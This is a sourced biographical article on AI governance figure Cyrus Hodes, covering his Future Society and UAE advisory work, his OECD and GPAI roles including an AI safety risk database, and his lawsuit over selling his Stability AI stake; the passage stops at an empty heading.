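# Cyrus Hodes: a career from The Future Society to AI Safety Connect

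## Who is Cyrus Hodes, and what part did he have in The Future Society?

Cyrus Hodes works on the governance and safety of artificial intelligence. He and Nicolas Miailhe founded AI Safety Connect, which brings government officials, AI companies and researchers together to discuss how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. *Cyrus Hodes*, a contributor's note on the law and security website Just Security, describes its work as "Track 1.5 diplomacy", meaning talks that include both officials and non-officials. He came to AI from security consulting in Afghanistan and the defence and robotics industries of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and from 2015 he ran an AI programme at The Future Society, a think tank that began at Harvard. Later he advised the UAE's minister for artificial intelligence and served as an expert at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. He also co-founded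 Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and later sued the company.

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm from misuse and from loss of human control. The two overlap a good deal. According to *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio named three targets for safety research at an AI Safety Connect meeting in September 2025: the concentration of market power and other power, abuse by bad actors, and AI that advances beyond human control. The first is also a governance problem, at least as much for lawmakers as for laboratories. Most of Hodes's work has been in governance, convening people and advising governments.

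### Paris, Afghanistan and the Gulf

Hodes gives the dates of his education in his *Complaint* (2023), which opened his lawsuit against Stability AI in a federal court in California. He lists a bachelor's degree from Sciences Po, the Paris university for political and social science, in June 1989; a master's with honours in defence, geostrategy and industrial dynamics from Paris II University in May 2004; and a master's in public administration from the Harvard Kennedy School in May 2007.

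Other documents support the two master's degrees. The French defence ministry's library holds his Paris II dissertation, Hodes (2004), a 126-leaf study of Afghanistan, its entanglement with Iran and Pakistan and its internal divisions. The catalogue entry matches the complaint on subject and year. The Harvard degree appears in the author's note to a 2007 book, published before any lawsuit. Support for the Sciences Po degree is thinner. Several biographies describe him as "educated at" Sciences Po, and in AI Commons' *Cyrus Hodes*, which he wrote in the first person, Hodes says he holds the two master's degrees and "studied (and subsequently taught)" at Sciences Po. That is compatible with a degree in 1989, but such a degree appears only in the complaint.

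None of his biographies covers the nine years between then and 1998, when Hodes went to Afghanistan with the aid organisation Solidarités. From 2001 he worked there as a consultant to companies, governments, think tanks and international organisations. These details come from the author's note to *The Search for Security in Post-Taliban Afghanistan* (Hodes and Sedra, 2007). A second French library record supports the account of his consulting. It is for *Evaluation du processus politique et de reconstruction en Afghanistan* (Pourtier, Hodes and Plichon, 2004), which assessed the country's political process and reconstruction for the defence ministry's directorate for strategic affairs.

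The book appeared as an Adelphi Paper, a series from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Hodes and Sedra explained why Afghans felt less safe in 2007 than they had hoped to be after the fall of the Taliban. They named warlords, the insurgency, the opium trade and ordinary crime as the threats. They thought the response fell well short because NATO struggled to find troops, donors underfunded and misdirected the rebuilding of the Afghan security forces, and corruption inside those institutions undid part of what was achieved. Hodes was by then a consultant on country and geopolitical risk and a senior fellow at the Center for Advanced Defense Studies in Washington. There is no mention of AI in the author's note. This is one of the better documented periods of his career, with a publisher and a ministry library as sources.

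After his studies, Hodes returned to Sciences Po to teach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cyrus Hodes* and the complaint both list his subject as international security, but neither gives the years.

According to the *Complaint*, Hodes moved to the UAE after Harvard and spent several years in the defence and robotics industries, though he names no employer in that document. An author's note from 2017 describes him as leading a biotechnology venture and a robotics start-up that works on autonomous guided vehicles (driverless carriers of the kind that move goods around warehouses). The start-up may be Smart City Robotics, which me.sh's *Cyrus Hodes* lists among the companies he co-founded, though that profile is unsigned and reads like advertising. Either way, Hodes was running businesses while he helped to lead the AI Initiative.

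### The Future Society and its AI Initiative

The Future Society started in 2014 at the Harvard Kennedy School and for some years included the school's name in its own. Its leading figure was Nicolas Miailhe, whose background was similar to Hodes's. Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Nicolas Miailhe* lists a master's in geostrategy and industrial dynamics from the same Paris university as Hodes, the same Harvard degree, and a job as regional director for South Asia at the aerospace and defence company Safran Sagem. Miailhe had also started a non-profit network between India and Europe in 2009 and co-convened another, on urban development, in 2012. He stayed with the Society for almost a decade and was its chief executive until December 2023, according to Foresight Institute's *Nicolas Miailhe*.

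At Harvard, Miailhe was interested in emerging technologies in general, cities and civic engagement. In 2015, he and Hodes set up a separate programme for AI, the AI Initiative, with Hodes as director. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2018), the journalist Jennifer Schenker describes it as a gathering of Harvard students, researchers, alumni and faculty, together with outside experts and business executives who wanted to understand how AI would affect business and society. According to Foresight Institute's *Cyrus Hodes*, the Initiative pursued its work at the OECD (the intergovernmental economic organisation whose AI Principles many governments later adopted), forums at the Kennedy School, a Japanese ministry and the French Parliament. Hodes also sat on the policy, well-being and general principles committees of an ethics initiative for autonomous systems run by the IEEE, the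 engineers' professional association. This shows that Hodes and the Initiative had access to these institutions, but evidence of what the Initiative changed there is much harder to find.

Its largest documented project was a public debate on AI governance, planned to last seven months. The organisers called their method collective intelligence. Participants joined discussion threads on a multilingual website, made proposals and voted on them. The topics included employment, security, warfare, healthcare, transport and regulation. Community managers kept the threads moving, and other staff, called "insight harvesters", regularly summarised the main points. The company Bluenove supplied the platform and the procedure. Hodes told The Innovator that the organisers had presented summaries at the UN in Geneva, the OECD in Paris and Toutiao in China, and that a final report would go to governments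 and international bodies. He wanted the debate to "confront and align value systems" across the United States, Europe, China, Japan, Russia and elsewhere.

Hodes reported that by January 2018, during its second phase, the debate had drawn over 400 participants, who had made almost 2,500 contributions, including votes. Visitors had spent nearly 800 hours on the site across more than 28,000 page views. That averages about six contributions per participant and less than two minutes per page view. The turnout is respectable for a specialist consultation but small for a worldwide civic debate. Hodes's measures of success covered gathering insights and informing citizens, but not whether a government had used the report.

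There is less evidence about the Global Data Access Framework. *Cyrus Hodes*, a profile from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives it as an example of the AI governance projects that Hodes led at the Initiative, but doesn't mention a date, partners or a result. The OECD's biography, also titled *Cyrus Hodes*, has almost the same sentence, so the two count as one piece of evidence, which Hodes probably supplied.

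Hodes set out his views from this period in *The Third Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Miailhe and Hodes, 2017). He and Miailhe attributed the revival of AI to the combination of very large data sets, machine learning (programs that find patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules), and cheap computing power rented over the internet. They argued that because AI systems need millions of examples to learn from, the companies with the largest databases would win, probably leading to a global oligopoly of about a dozen American and Chinese firms. Consumers, they wrote, become in a way "commodities to train AI systems". They left open whether new jobs would replace the old ones or whether the result would be mass unemployment, abuses or "loss of control over decision-making processes", and said this would depend on how fast and how widely the technology spread.

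The same article contains an early statement by Hodes on the risks that AI Safety Connect now works on. He and Miailhe distinguished narrow AI, which works only within the task it was built for, from artificial general intelligence, which could do any intellectual task a human can. They reported that experts' guesses about when general intelligence would arrive ranged from ten years to never, and they expected it to multiply the social and economic consequences of AI by at least ten. They also discussed superintelligence, a system that improves itself at an accelerating rate. They called that scenario speculative and its consequences "potentially existential", and asked for a reasonable debate about it, conducted with "transparency and moderation". The rest of *The Third Age of Artificial Intelligence* deals only with the machine learning of the day. So in 2017 Hodes took the argument about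 loss of control seriously enough to put it in print, but he worked mainly on the economics and politics of existing systems.

The survey was written for general readers. It appeared in the opening part of *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in the City* (Miailhe, 2017), a special issue that Miailhe edited himself, so it did not need an outside editor's approval. Its two author's notes are the most useful part for the history of The Future Society.

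### Did Hodes co-found the Society?

In those notes, Miailhe is "Co-founder and President" of The Future Society, while Hodes is "Vice-President and Director for AI" and is not called a co-founder. The only thing he is listed as founding is the AI Initiative, in 2015, "under The Future Society". The notes were published three years after the Society began, in an issue that Miailhe edited.

Biographies from the following years give the same account. An undated one-page biography from his time as adviser to the UAE minister, *Cyrus Hodes*, describes him as a co-founder of the AI Initiative "within The Future Society". Foresight Institute lists him as a senior adviser to the Society. The Stanford HAI profile, which dates from after he left Stability AI, lists companies he co-founded but refers only to "the AI Initiative of The Future Society".

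Later sources credit Hodes with a larger role, as a founder. His *Complaint* of July 2023 makes the claim cautiously, describing The Future Society as a Massachusetts nonprofit that he "helped found". *Cyrus Hodes*, a biography from the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, where he is a fellow, says that he "co-founded The Future Society" and chaired its AI Initiative. In 2025 Communications of the ACM introduced Miailhe and Hodes as "co-founders of The Future Society". The magazine is independent of both men, but its reporter was covering an event they had organised, and background in such articles usually comes from the organisers. Hodes's lawyers also had reason to describe his past generously in the complaint, because much of his case rested on the credibility and contacts he had brought to Stability AI.

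Zonebourse's *Hodes Cyrus*, a profile on a financial-data site, lists him as founder of the Society and its co-chairman from 2015 to 2021. It also dates the founding to 2015. The Society was founded a year earlier, but the AI Initiative was founded in 2015, which suggests that the profile's compiler confused the two.

Hodes's complaint also conflicts with the older sources on the order of events. According to the complaint, he founded the AI Initiative "at the Harvard Kennedy School", and it was "subsequently folded into" The Future Society. That would mean the Initiative existed independently first, and Hodes brought it into the Society as something like a partner. But The Innovator's introduction and the author's notes of 2017 both place the Initiative inside the Society from the start. So does Tufts Institute for Global Leadership's *Nicolas Miailhe, Senior Visiting Research Fellow at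 Harvard Kennedy School*, which describes Miailhe as co-founding the Society in 2014 and then the Initiative "under" it in 2015.

This is a guess, but the accounts may conflict only because "The Future Society" refers to two things, the group that Miailhe and others started at Harvard in 2014 and the nonprofit corporation registered in Massachusetts. If the corporation came after 2015, Hodes could have helped set it up without having been there at the beginning, and the Initiative could have passed from the Harvard group into the corporation. Both "helped found" and "folded into" would then be defensible. The biographies of Miailhe also leave room for Hodes to have been a founder, because they say that Miailhe co-founded the Society and do not name the others.

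The biographies and the complaint better support the narrower reading, that Hodes co-founded the AI Initiative within an organisation that already existed and was its vice-president by 2017. The Society's incorporation papers, or its own list of founders, would settle the matter.

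## What has he done for governments and international bodies?

Hodes became adviser to Omar bin Sultan Al Olama, whom the UAE appointed in October 2017, at age 27, as the world's first minister for artificial intelligence. The country had launched an AI strategy earlier the same week, and its prime minister wanted it to become the "world's most prepared country" for AI, according to GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*. Al Olama came from the Prime Minister's Office and was also managing director of the World Government Summit, an annual conference in Dubai where Hodes did his best-known work in the UAE.

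### Adviser to the minister

Hodes oversaw work on international AI governance and on using AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, according to *Cyrus Hodes*, a one-page biography from his time in the post. The OECD also lists him as "Advisor to the UAE Minister for AI" in an expert group to which governments sent delegates. This listing is better evidence than a biography because the UAE presumably put him forward.

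The dates are less certain, but he most likely held the post from 2018 to 2019 or 2020. A February 2018 press release about an event held under the minister's auspices described Hodes only as director of the AI Initiative, although a government post would have been clearly relevant. He was an adviser by the time the OECD group finished its work in early 2019. Foresight Institute's *Cyrus Hodes*, which must date from 2020 or later because it also lists GPAI as his affiliation, states that he "most recently served" as adviser. As an adviser he had no authority of his own, and no source credits him with a particular UAE law or policy.

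### The Dubai roundtables

The event in that press release was the first Global Governance of AI Roundtable, which some sources call a forum, on 10 February 2018. The Future Society's *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018) put attendance at almost 100 people from over 20 countries. They spent a day on AI in transport, healthcare, energy, finance and the law, using the same "collective intelligence" approach as the AI Initiative's online debate.

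The organisers published a summary report, whose main points are preserved in the briefing for the following year's meeting. Juárez Mojica (2019), a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, attached the briefing to his account of the trip. The 2018 participants outlined a governance system with four levels: central values such as human dignity, general ethical principles, public policy instruments such as legislation, and practical instruments such as standards and technical controls. They also proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new technology under supervision, and government-sponsored evaluations of AI systems. National AI safety institutes now carry out such evaluations, but there is no evidence that the Dubai report contributed to this.

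The second roundtable, in February 2019, was larger and better prepared. World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable* puts attendance at 250. The organisers drafted background papers on 14 topics, planned two rounds of calls with the experts beforehand and assigned each participant to four topics. Emirates 24/7 (2019) reported that representatives of UNESCO, the OECD and the IEEE attended. It also covered a session on a "global data commons", a shared pool of data for AI projects. That session drew on some 35 position papers, and participants considered access to good data the largest obstacle.

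One of the 14 topics was how to govern the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Emerj (2019), a market research company whose founder took part, reported that Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, chaired the session. It added that AGI was not yet a main concern of people in AI policy but was "still on the map". Havrda (2019), in *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019*, listed support for a "CERN for AI" among the conclusions. This project, named after the European particle physics laboratory, would be a joint effort to build AGI, with separate agreements on how to distribute the benefits. Havrda's own subcommittee, on economic and social change, discussed taxing companies according to how much of their users' attention they take up.

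According to Stanford's *Cyrus Hodes*, Hodes convened the roundtable for two years as the minister's adviser. That looks slightly wrong for 2018. The Future Society wrote at the time that its AI Initiative "was invited to contribute to the organization and deliberations", so Hodes probably helped with the first meeting from outside the government and the second from inside it. Emerj credited the IEEE and The Future Society with organising the 2019 meeting well, and neither Emerj nor Havrda mentioned Hodes. His biographies are the only source for the claim that he led the roundtables, though it fits both of his jobs.

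The organisers wanted the roundtable to become "the world's authoritative forum" on AI governance and to produce a framework with international legitimacy. It achieved neither goal. Attendees described ideas and contacts rather than commitments. Juárez Mojica told his colleagues that the trip had let him present Mexico's view and collect first-hand information for the regulator's plans.

### The OECD's expert groups

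The UAE's AI ministry hosted the fourth meeting of the OECD's expert group on AI, known as AIGO, in Dubai on 8 and 9 February 2019, just before the roundtable. According to Juárez Mojica, the group reviewed its proposed principles for trustworthy AI and approved the text in general, for the OECD's council to consider later that year. The OECD's AI Principles of May 2019 grew out of this draft.

Hodes was one of 55 members of AIGO. Most of the others were government officials, but some came from companies such as Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, and Miailhe took part as an invited expert. This is the closest Hodes is known to have come to international rule-making. However, the experts only drafted the principles, which governments then adopted and which are not legally binding. There is no record of which passages, if any, Hodes influenced.

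He also belonged to ONE AI, the OECD's later network of AI experts. The OECD's directory entry, *Cyrus Hodes*, labels him a "Former ONE AI participant" and lists him in an expert group on computing and climate. The OECD appears to have written those labels itself, but not the biography below them.

### GPAI and the pandemic

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) grew out of plans that Canada and France developed during their G7 presidencies in 2018 and 2019, according to LexBlog. It started in 2020. Its members are governments, which approve the work plan, and its expert working groups carry out projects and write reports. The experts advise but cannot set policy or commit governments to anything, and GPAI's early reports carry a notice that they reflect the experts' personal opinions. In July 2024 GPAI entered an "integrated partnership" with the OECD, which brought GPAI's projects under the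 OECD.

Hodes's first documented role at GPAI was minor. GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020) lists him as one of the group's two observers, alongside 21 members. The group's first project was to catalogue AI tools for fighting COVID-19 and assess the promising ones. It received five bids for the work, and a steering committee chose The Future Society, the parent of Hodes's AI Initiative. The resulting study's acknowledgments list Hodes as an observer, not on the steering committee, and there is no evidence that he influenced the decision.

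He was still an observer a year later, according to GPAI's *AI and Pandemic Response Working Group* (2021). By then The Future Society had found 66 AI systems, which the group cut to a shortlist of 26 and then to 11 initial candidates for partnership. *Artificial Intelligence for Global Health*, by CEIMIA, GPAI's centre in Montreal, credits Hodes as a collaborator on the project's first phase. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Cyrus Hodes* describes him as "with" the pandemic group, which could leave readers thinking he was a full member.

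The same biography lists him on GPAI's climate change and biodiversity committee, and the Stanford profile also lists an agriculture committee. His biographies are the only sources for these two roles, and they don't mention anything he did in them.

### SAFE and GRASP

His most substantial work for GPAI was on the Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE) project. In late 2023 the G7 governments asked GPAI for practical projects on the safety of generative AI. Hodes and another GPAI expert, Inma Martinez, had been pressing for such a project, and in 2024 they became its co-leads. According to GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *SAFE Project*, Martinez covered the technical safety and data governance of large language models, while Hodes covered AGI. An open call to about 400 experts produced a team of 18, which began work in October 2024 and finished by the end of the year, after one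 plenary and seven working group meetings.

The plan was to identify existing safety measures, assess whether they work, and present solutions to governments. Hodes's track mostly completed the first step. It produced a searchable database, which Hodes and Corruble (2025) described in a short report, *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape*. The database sorts risks into misuse, harmful side effects on society, and loss of control, and links each risk to measures against it. Articles on the measures describe how they work and where they fall short. Policymakers and funders can see gaps where a risk has few or no measures attached.

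Linking risks to remedies is sensible, and more useful to an official than another list of dangers. But the first version had only about 80 articles. Hodes and Corruble acknowledged that it "primarily catalogs available solutions" and does not comprehensively evaluate how effective they are, so an official could learn that a technique exists without learning whether to rely on it. In their summary, they promise a database of the organisations and researchers working on safety, but a later chapter lists this information as a planned addition. The published report has a placeholder where the database's web address should be. Updates depended on funding that Hodes and Corruble had not yet settled, which matters because the field moves so fast.

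SAFE's other report, *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025), reviewed how AI safety institutes and developers test their models, including by deliberately attacking them and trying to interpret their inner workings. The group also found that engineers, regulators and policymakers use words like "safety" and "alignment" in different senses, and recommended common definitions. Hodes steered the overall project with Martinez but was not an author of this report.

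Both reports appeared on the OECD's website in September 2025, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Publication of the SAFE Project Report* (2025). They are not OECD policy, and each opens with a notice that GPAI and OECD members did not have to approve it and that it should not be taken to reflect their positions.

The database is also called GRASP, short for Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness, and is a project of the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, a public policy school in Dubai. According to the OECD's *AI safety solutions mapping*, the school expanded the original SAFE proposal with support from the Future of Life Institute and offered the results back to GPAI. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, supervised the technical work, and Apart Research and a Beijing safety institute helped review the literature. The school's *Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness*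 describes a wider aim of assessing and deploying safety measures as well as mapping them, but only the map exists.

The school launched GRASP in Paris on 9 February 2025, at the first AI Safety Connect meeting. Hodes and Corruble write that the mapping project "was conceived in preparation for" that meeting. A G7 request, a Dubai school, a private funder and Hodes's own event thus all contributed to GRASP. ITEdgeNews (2025) reported at the launch that it covered more than 80 types of risk and over 200 solutions. The report dated a month later has only about 80 articles on risks and solutions combined. Both counts may be right, since one article can cover several solutions, but the smaller one gives a better idea of how much there was to read.

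Hodes's staff page at the school, *Cyrus Hodes*, describes him as a non-resident fellow who leads GRASP. ITEdgeNews reported that he coordinated the partners and connected their work with GPAI and the OECD. CeSIA did most of the research.

### The European Parliament and Singapore

His link to the European Parliament is the hardest to confirm. The Federation of American Scientists' biography calls him a member of the "European Parliament STOA international Panel". STOA is the Parliament's panel on science and technology and has an advisory role (STOA, 2024). Its members are all members of the Parliament, so Hodes cannot have sat on it. He may have belonged to its International Advisory Board, which met in 2021 to discuss the EU's proposed AI Act (Boucher and Pierer, 2021, *STOA meets its International Advisory Board to discuss the Artificial Intelligence Act*). No known document from the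 Parliament confirms that he was a member of the board.

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) names Hodes among the contributors, as does the conference's page, *Cyrus Hodes*. A committee of eight scientists wrote the draft and revised it after several rounds of participants' comments. The document covers technical research and leaves out policy, which is Hodes's main field. He attended as a partner in an investment firm, 1infinity Ventures. His name on the list shows that he took part in the discussion, alongside researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it is little evidence of how much he shaped the text.

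### What he still held in 2026

Most of these posts had ended by 2026. He had left the UAE ministry years earlier, SAFE had finished, and the OECD listed him as a former member of its network. His OECD entry still includes the computing and climate group, without dates. The fellowship in Dubai is the most likely to have continued, because the school still had his page online in 2026. But that page also describes him as co-leading SAFE, so it must be out of date. His Just Security author page, *Cyrus Hodes*, lists only one position, founder of AI Safety Connect.

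## What has he built in the AI industry, and why did he sue Stability AI?

Hodes's work in Dubai also led to his best-known business venture, Stability AI. At the World Government Summit in February 2019, he met Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager with whom he later started the company. Most of what is known about their work together comes from Hodes's *Complaint* against Mostaque and the company, which gives only his side. The emails and messages it quotes from the time are better evidence than the rest of its account, although Hodes's lawyers chose which ones to quote.

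### Starting the company

According to Hodes, Mostaque wanted to become known in AI but had little professional experience in it. Hodes arranged meetings for him at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2019 and an invitation to speak at Davos in January 2020. Around that time, the two came up with the idea for Stability AI.

The name Stability AI seems to have been meant literally, since one early plan was to use AI to stabilize the world oil market. Hodes got a meeting about it with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which declined. Another plan, Project Ananas, was to use AI to promote religious tolerance and thereby calm politics in the Middle East. They pitched it to the UAE's interior ministry in early 2020, but nobody funded it.

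Hodes and Mostaque incorporated Stability AI in Delaware in early October 2020. Mostaque, as chief executive, took 70% of the shares and ran operations and technology. Hodes received 15% and handled partnerships, fundraising and government relations. The remaining 15% went to a third founder, who mainly contributed some working capital. Hodes says he worked full time for about 18 months for almost no pay and spent more than $15,000 of his own money on company expenses. In a May 2020 email, Mostaque described the company as "in an enviable position thanks to Cyrus's hard work in particular".

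Hodes has a stronger claim to be a founder of Stability AI than of The Future Society. Journalists independent of him, including Metz and Bergen (2024) in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny and staff*, call him a co-founder. The company's lawyers later argued that he was hired as a contractor and received his shares in that role. That may matter legally, but 15% of a new company, his without a waiting period, looks like a founder's stake.

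A former colleague's lawsuit also supports Hodes. Tayab Waseem, Stability AI's chief scientific officer from July 2020 to July 2021, cited an investor presentation that listed three leaders: Mostaque, Hodes and himself. According to Vice's *Stability AI Co-Founder Sued CEO for 10 Percent of the Company*, Waseem filed his suit on 18 May 2023 and withdrew it the same day. He alleged that Hodes and Mostaque had agreed in March 2021 to give him 10% of the company instead of a salary. Hodes does not mention this promise in his own complaint, filed two months later, and no court tested Waseem's claim.

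### The COVID-19 project

Stability AI's main project in its first years was Collective and Augmented Intelligence Against COVID-19 (CAIAC), which began in about March 2020. Hodes and Mostaque thought governments were responding badly to the pandemic because they could not absorb so much information quickly enough. CAIAC was meant to map research on the virus and the measures governments had tried, so that officials could compare those measures and choose better ones. It would combine AI with "collective intelligence", the method Hodes's AI Initiative had used in its public debate.

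Hodes found most of the backers. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI collaborated on the project, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave money, and in June 2020 Hodes brought in The Future Society as a partner. With Waseem's help he also secured support from the Trinity Challenge, a coalition of universities, foundations and companies that funds work on health emergencies. The British government agreed to help pay for programmers. Hodes says he raised about $500,000 in total. He also promoted CAIAC at a G20 event in Riyadh and at the Paris Peace Forum in the autumn of 2020.

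The software was due in November 2020. By April 2021, partners were complaining to Hodes that they had received nothing. On 20 May, The Future Society wrote to Mostaque about a "delivery crisis", and on 1 June Hodes warned him that the Trinity Challenge was considering cancelling its contract. Hodes wrote that they would have to find "an honorable way out" with their partners, who he said also included UNESCO and the World Health Organization. Hodes says Mostaque claimed to deliver the project in mid-July, but without a working website.

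The Future Society ended its agreement on 28 July 2021, citing "repeated failure to deliver". It had not received even a prototype, and it also complained of poor communication about the project's finances.

Hodes blames Mostaque, who was responsible for the software. The Society's emails support Hodes on this point. It wrote them two years before the lawsuit, when it had lost patience with the company. But Hodes told Mostaque in June 2021 that he had "zero visibility" into Mostaque's work. If that was true, Hodes had spent a year recommending a product to governments and foundations without being able to check whether it was being built.

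### A 15% stake for $100

Hodes asked to leave in mid-July 2021, about two weeks before The Future Society pulled out. He says he feared for his reputation and understood from Mostaque that the company would probably close. He agreed to sell his million shares for $100, the price he had paid.

On 4 October 2021 Mostaque bought 800,000 of Hodes's shares for $80. On 21 May 2022 he emailed Hodes to ask for the remaining 200,000 and offered $20, and Hodes signed. Hodes had expected the company to be the buyer, but the contracts named Mostaque personally. The money came from Stability AI's British company, so Hodes argues that Mostaque was acting as chief executive and that the company shares the blame.

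In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a program that anyone could download and modify to produce pictures from written descriptions. The same month the company raised $101 million from venture capital firms at a valuation of $1 billion. By March 2023 it was seeking more money at a valuation of about $4 billion. The table shows what Hodes's shares would have been worth at those valuations.

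| Sale | Shares | Part of the company | Price paid | At $1 billion | At $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 800,000 | 12% | $80 | $120 million | $480 million |
| May 2022 | 200,000 | 3% | $20 | $30 million | $120 million |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 15% | $100 | $150 million | $600 million |

These values are "undiluted", meaning they ignore the new shares a company issues when it raises money. The $1 billion valuation included the $101 million investors had just put in, so those investors owned about 10% of the company. Hodes's 15% would have shrunk to about 13.5%, worth roughly $135 million, and to less if the company had issued shares to anyone else.

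The $600 million figure is much less certain because it depends on Stability AI's asking price. Mollman (2023), in *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100*, repeated a similar figure from the complaint. Semafor's *Co-founder of Stability AI, worth billions, says he was tricked into selling* (2023) reported that the company struggled to raise money at a $4 billion valuation and instead took $25 million in a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

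### What Hodes alleges

Hodes alleges that Mostaque hid Stability AI's turn to image generation and its negotiations with investors from him. He argues that Mostaque, as majority shareholder and a director, had a duty to tell him about both before buying his shares.

On the first point, Hodes cites what Mostaque told him before each sale. Three days before the October sale, Mostaque wrote that he was "fully" pivoting the company to climate, which Hodes took to mean more unprofitable work for governments. In May 2022, Mostaque wrote that they were "focusing on Eleuther" (EleutherAI, a non-profit research group). Hodes says both statements were false and that each persuaded him his shares were nearly worthless.

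Hodes relies largely on Mostaque's public remarks to show that the change had already happened. Mostaque said in podcasts that he had the idea for an image generator while ill with COVID-19, which Hodes dates to late 2020. In June 2021 the company acquired specialised AI processors, supposedly for climate work. On 2 September Mostaque posted an AI-generated landscape on Twitter, and later that autumn he posted a picture of Boris Johnson made from a written prompt. Hodes argues that such images would have required money and months of work, and alleges that some of the money was meant for CAIAC.

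The evidence about fundraising concerns only the second sale. Jim O'Shaughnessy, whose firm invested in August 2022, said publicly that he had begun examining the company in April, a month before Mostaque asked for the last shares. Hodes also suggests a motive: start-ups often buy out inactive shareholders before raising money, because new investors dislike large stakes held by people who no longer work there.

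### What the company answers

Stability AI told reporters that the suit was "without merit". Lexis Legal News' *Cyrus Hodes v. Mohammad Amad Mostaque, et al* summarises a brief of 6 March 2024 by the company's lawyers. They say that Hodes demanded to leave, proposed the sale himself and now wants a "windfall" from a success he had no part in. They deny that the defendants owed him any information about the company's direction, and say that he had every opportunity to look into its work on images. They also argue that he has no facts showing that Mostaque was lying when he wrote about climate or EleutherAI, and that a plan that later changed, or was one of several, would not be fraud.

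Hodes replied in April 2024 that these were "concrete lies" and not vague optimism. He added that internal documents forecast a value of $100 million or more within weeks, and that he had to rely on Mostaque because he could see little of the company himself.

Hodes's case looks stronger for the second sale, in May 2022, than for the first, in October 2021. Mostaque approached him about the second sale, which weakens the argument that Hodes initiated the sales, and at least one investor was already examining the company. But that sale covered only a fifth of his shares. Before the first sale, Hodes had been trying to leave for months, for reasons largely unrelated to the company's next product, and his complaint doesn't show that investors were then offering anything close to $1 billion.

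Both sides can use the Twitter posts. The posts suggest that Mostaque was working on images before the first sale, but they were public, and twelve days before the second sale, Mostaque announced a "huge number of open AI art models" to come. Hodes says that he did not follow Mostaque on Twitter, and that he would have taken the posts for a personal interest anyway because they did not mention Stability AI. That explains why he suspected nothing, but it also makes the early posts weaker evidence that the company had changed its business. He does not claim to have asked Mostaque how the company was doing before he signed in May.

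His claims about Stable Diffusion also seem to conflict. He alleges that Mostaque diverted the company's resources to create it, but he also accuses Mostaque of exaggerating Stability AI's part and says that researchers at a German university developed it. Both can be true if the company paid for some of the work, and Semafor reported that Stability AI did fund outside researchers. But that arrangement makes it harder to say when the company itself took up image generation, and much of the argument about the first sale depends on that timing.

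### From California to Delaware

Hodes's lawyers first contacted Stability AI in December 2022. On 13 July 2023 they sued in the federal court for Northern California, where Law360's *Hodes v. Mostaque et al* (2023) lists Maxine Chesney as the judge. They asked the court to undo the sales or award Hodes the value of the shares, and to add punitive damages. The claims included fraud, breach of Mostaque's duty to a fellow shareholder and, as a fallback, payment for the work Hodes had done.

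On 16 October, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued in their motion that Hodes "suffers from a clear case of seller's remorse" (Konnath, 2023, *Stability AI CEO Says AI Expert Merely Has 'Seller's Remorse'*). They also objected to being sued in California, according to *Stability AI Defendants Say Remorse Over Share Sale Can’t Form Basis Of* (Mealey's, 2023). Hodes had argued that the share contracts allowed him to sue there because Stability AI's main office was in San Francisco when the company was formed.

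Hodes then sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law (case No. 2024-0015-JTL). Judging by the low case number, he seems to have filed in the first days of 2024. He made the same claims, and probably changed courts to get around the objection to California, since Stability AI is incorporated in Delaware. There is no public account of how the federal case ended. The defendants again asked for dismissal, and *Propriety Of $100 Stability AI Stock Sale At Issue In Delaware Briefing* (Mealey's, 2024) summarised their argument as "buyer's remorse". Hodes was the seller, so this must be the same point as before.

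The last reported step in the Delaware case is Hodes's brief of 19 April 2024, and no ruling, settlement or dismissal is known. The court has probably decided the motion since then, and its docket would show the result. Until the result is known, it would be wrong to describe Hodes either as the victim of a fraud or as someone who merely sold too early.

Mostaque resigned as chief executive and left the board in March 2024. Metz and Bergen link his departure to quarrels with investors and the loss of senior staff. Coatue, one of those investors, had taken part in the 2022 funding round, according to Silicon UK's *Stability AI Co-Founder Says He Was Tricked Into Selling Stake For $100*. By the time Mostaque left, the start-up had explored a sale, so Hodes might receive much less than the figures in his complaint even if he won completely.

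### Other ventures

By July 2023 Hodes had co-founded another company, AIGC Chain, whose name uses a common abbreviation for AI-generated content. Semafor described it as a start-up combining AI with blockchain, the type of shared digital record used by cryptocurrencies. Within a year of Stable Diffusion's release, Hodes therefore had his own business in the field that he says Mostaque had concealed from him. AIGC Chain apparently later became infinitio.ai, but there is no reliable account of its products, its customers or whether it still operates.

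Hodes has also worked as an investor. Only his partnership in 1infinity Ventures has a firm date, April 2025, when he attended the Singapore conference. His connections to two other venture capital firms, FoundersX Ventures and Lionheart Ventures, are harder to confirm, and there is no good evidence of when he joined them, which investments he chose or how they performed. His mentoring at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, is also harder to confirm.

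## What is AI Safety Connect, and what does Hodes want it to achieve?

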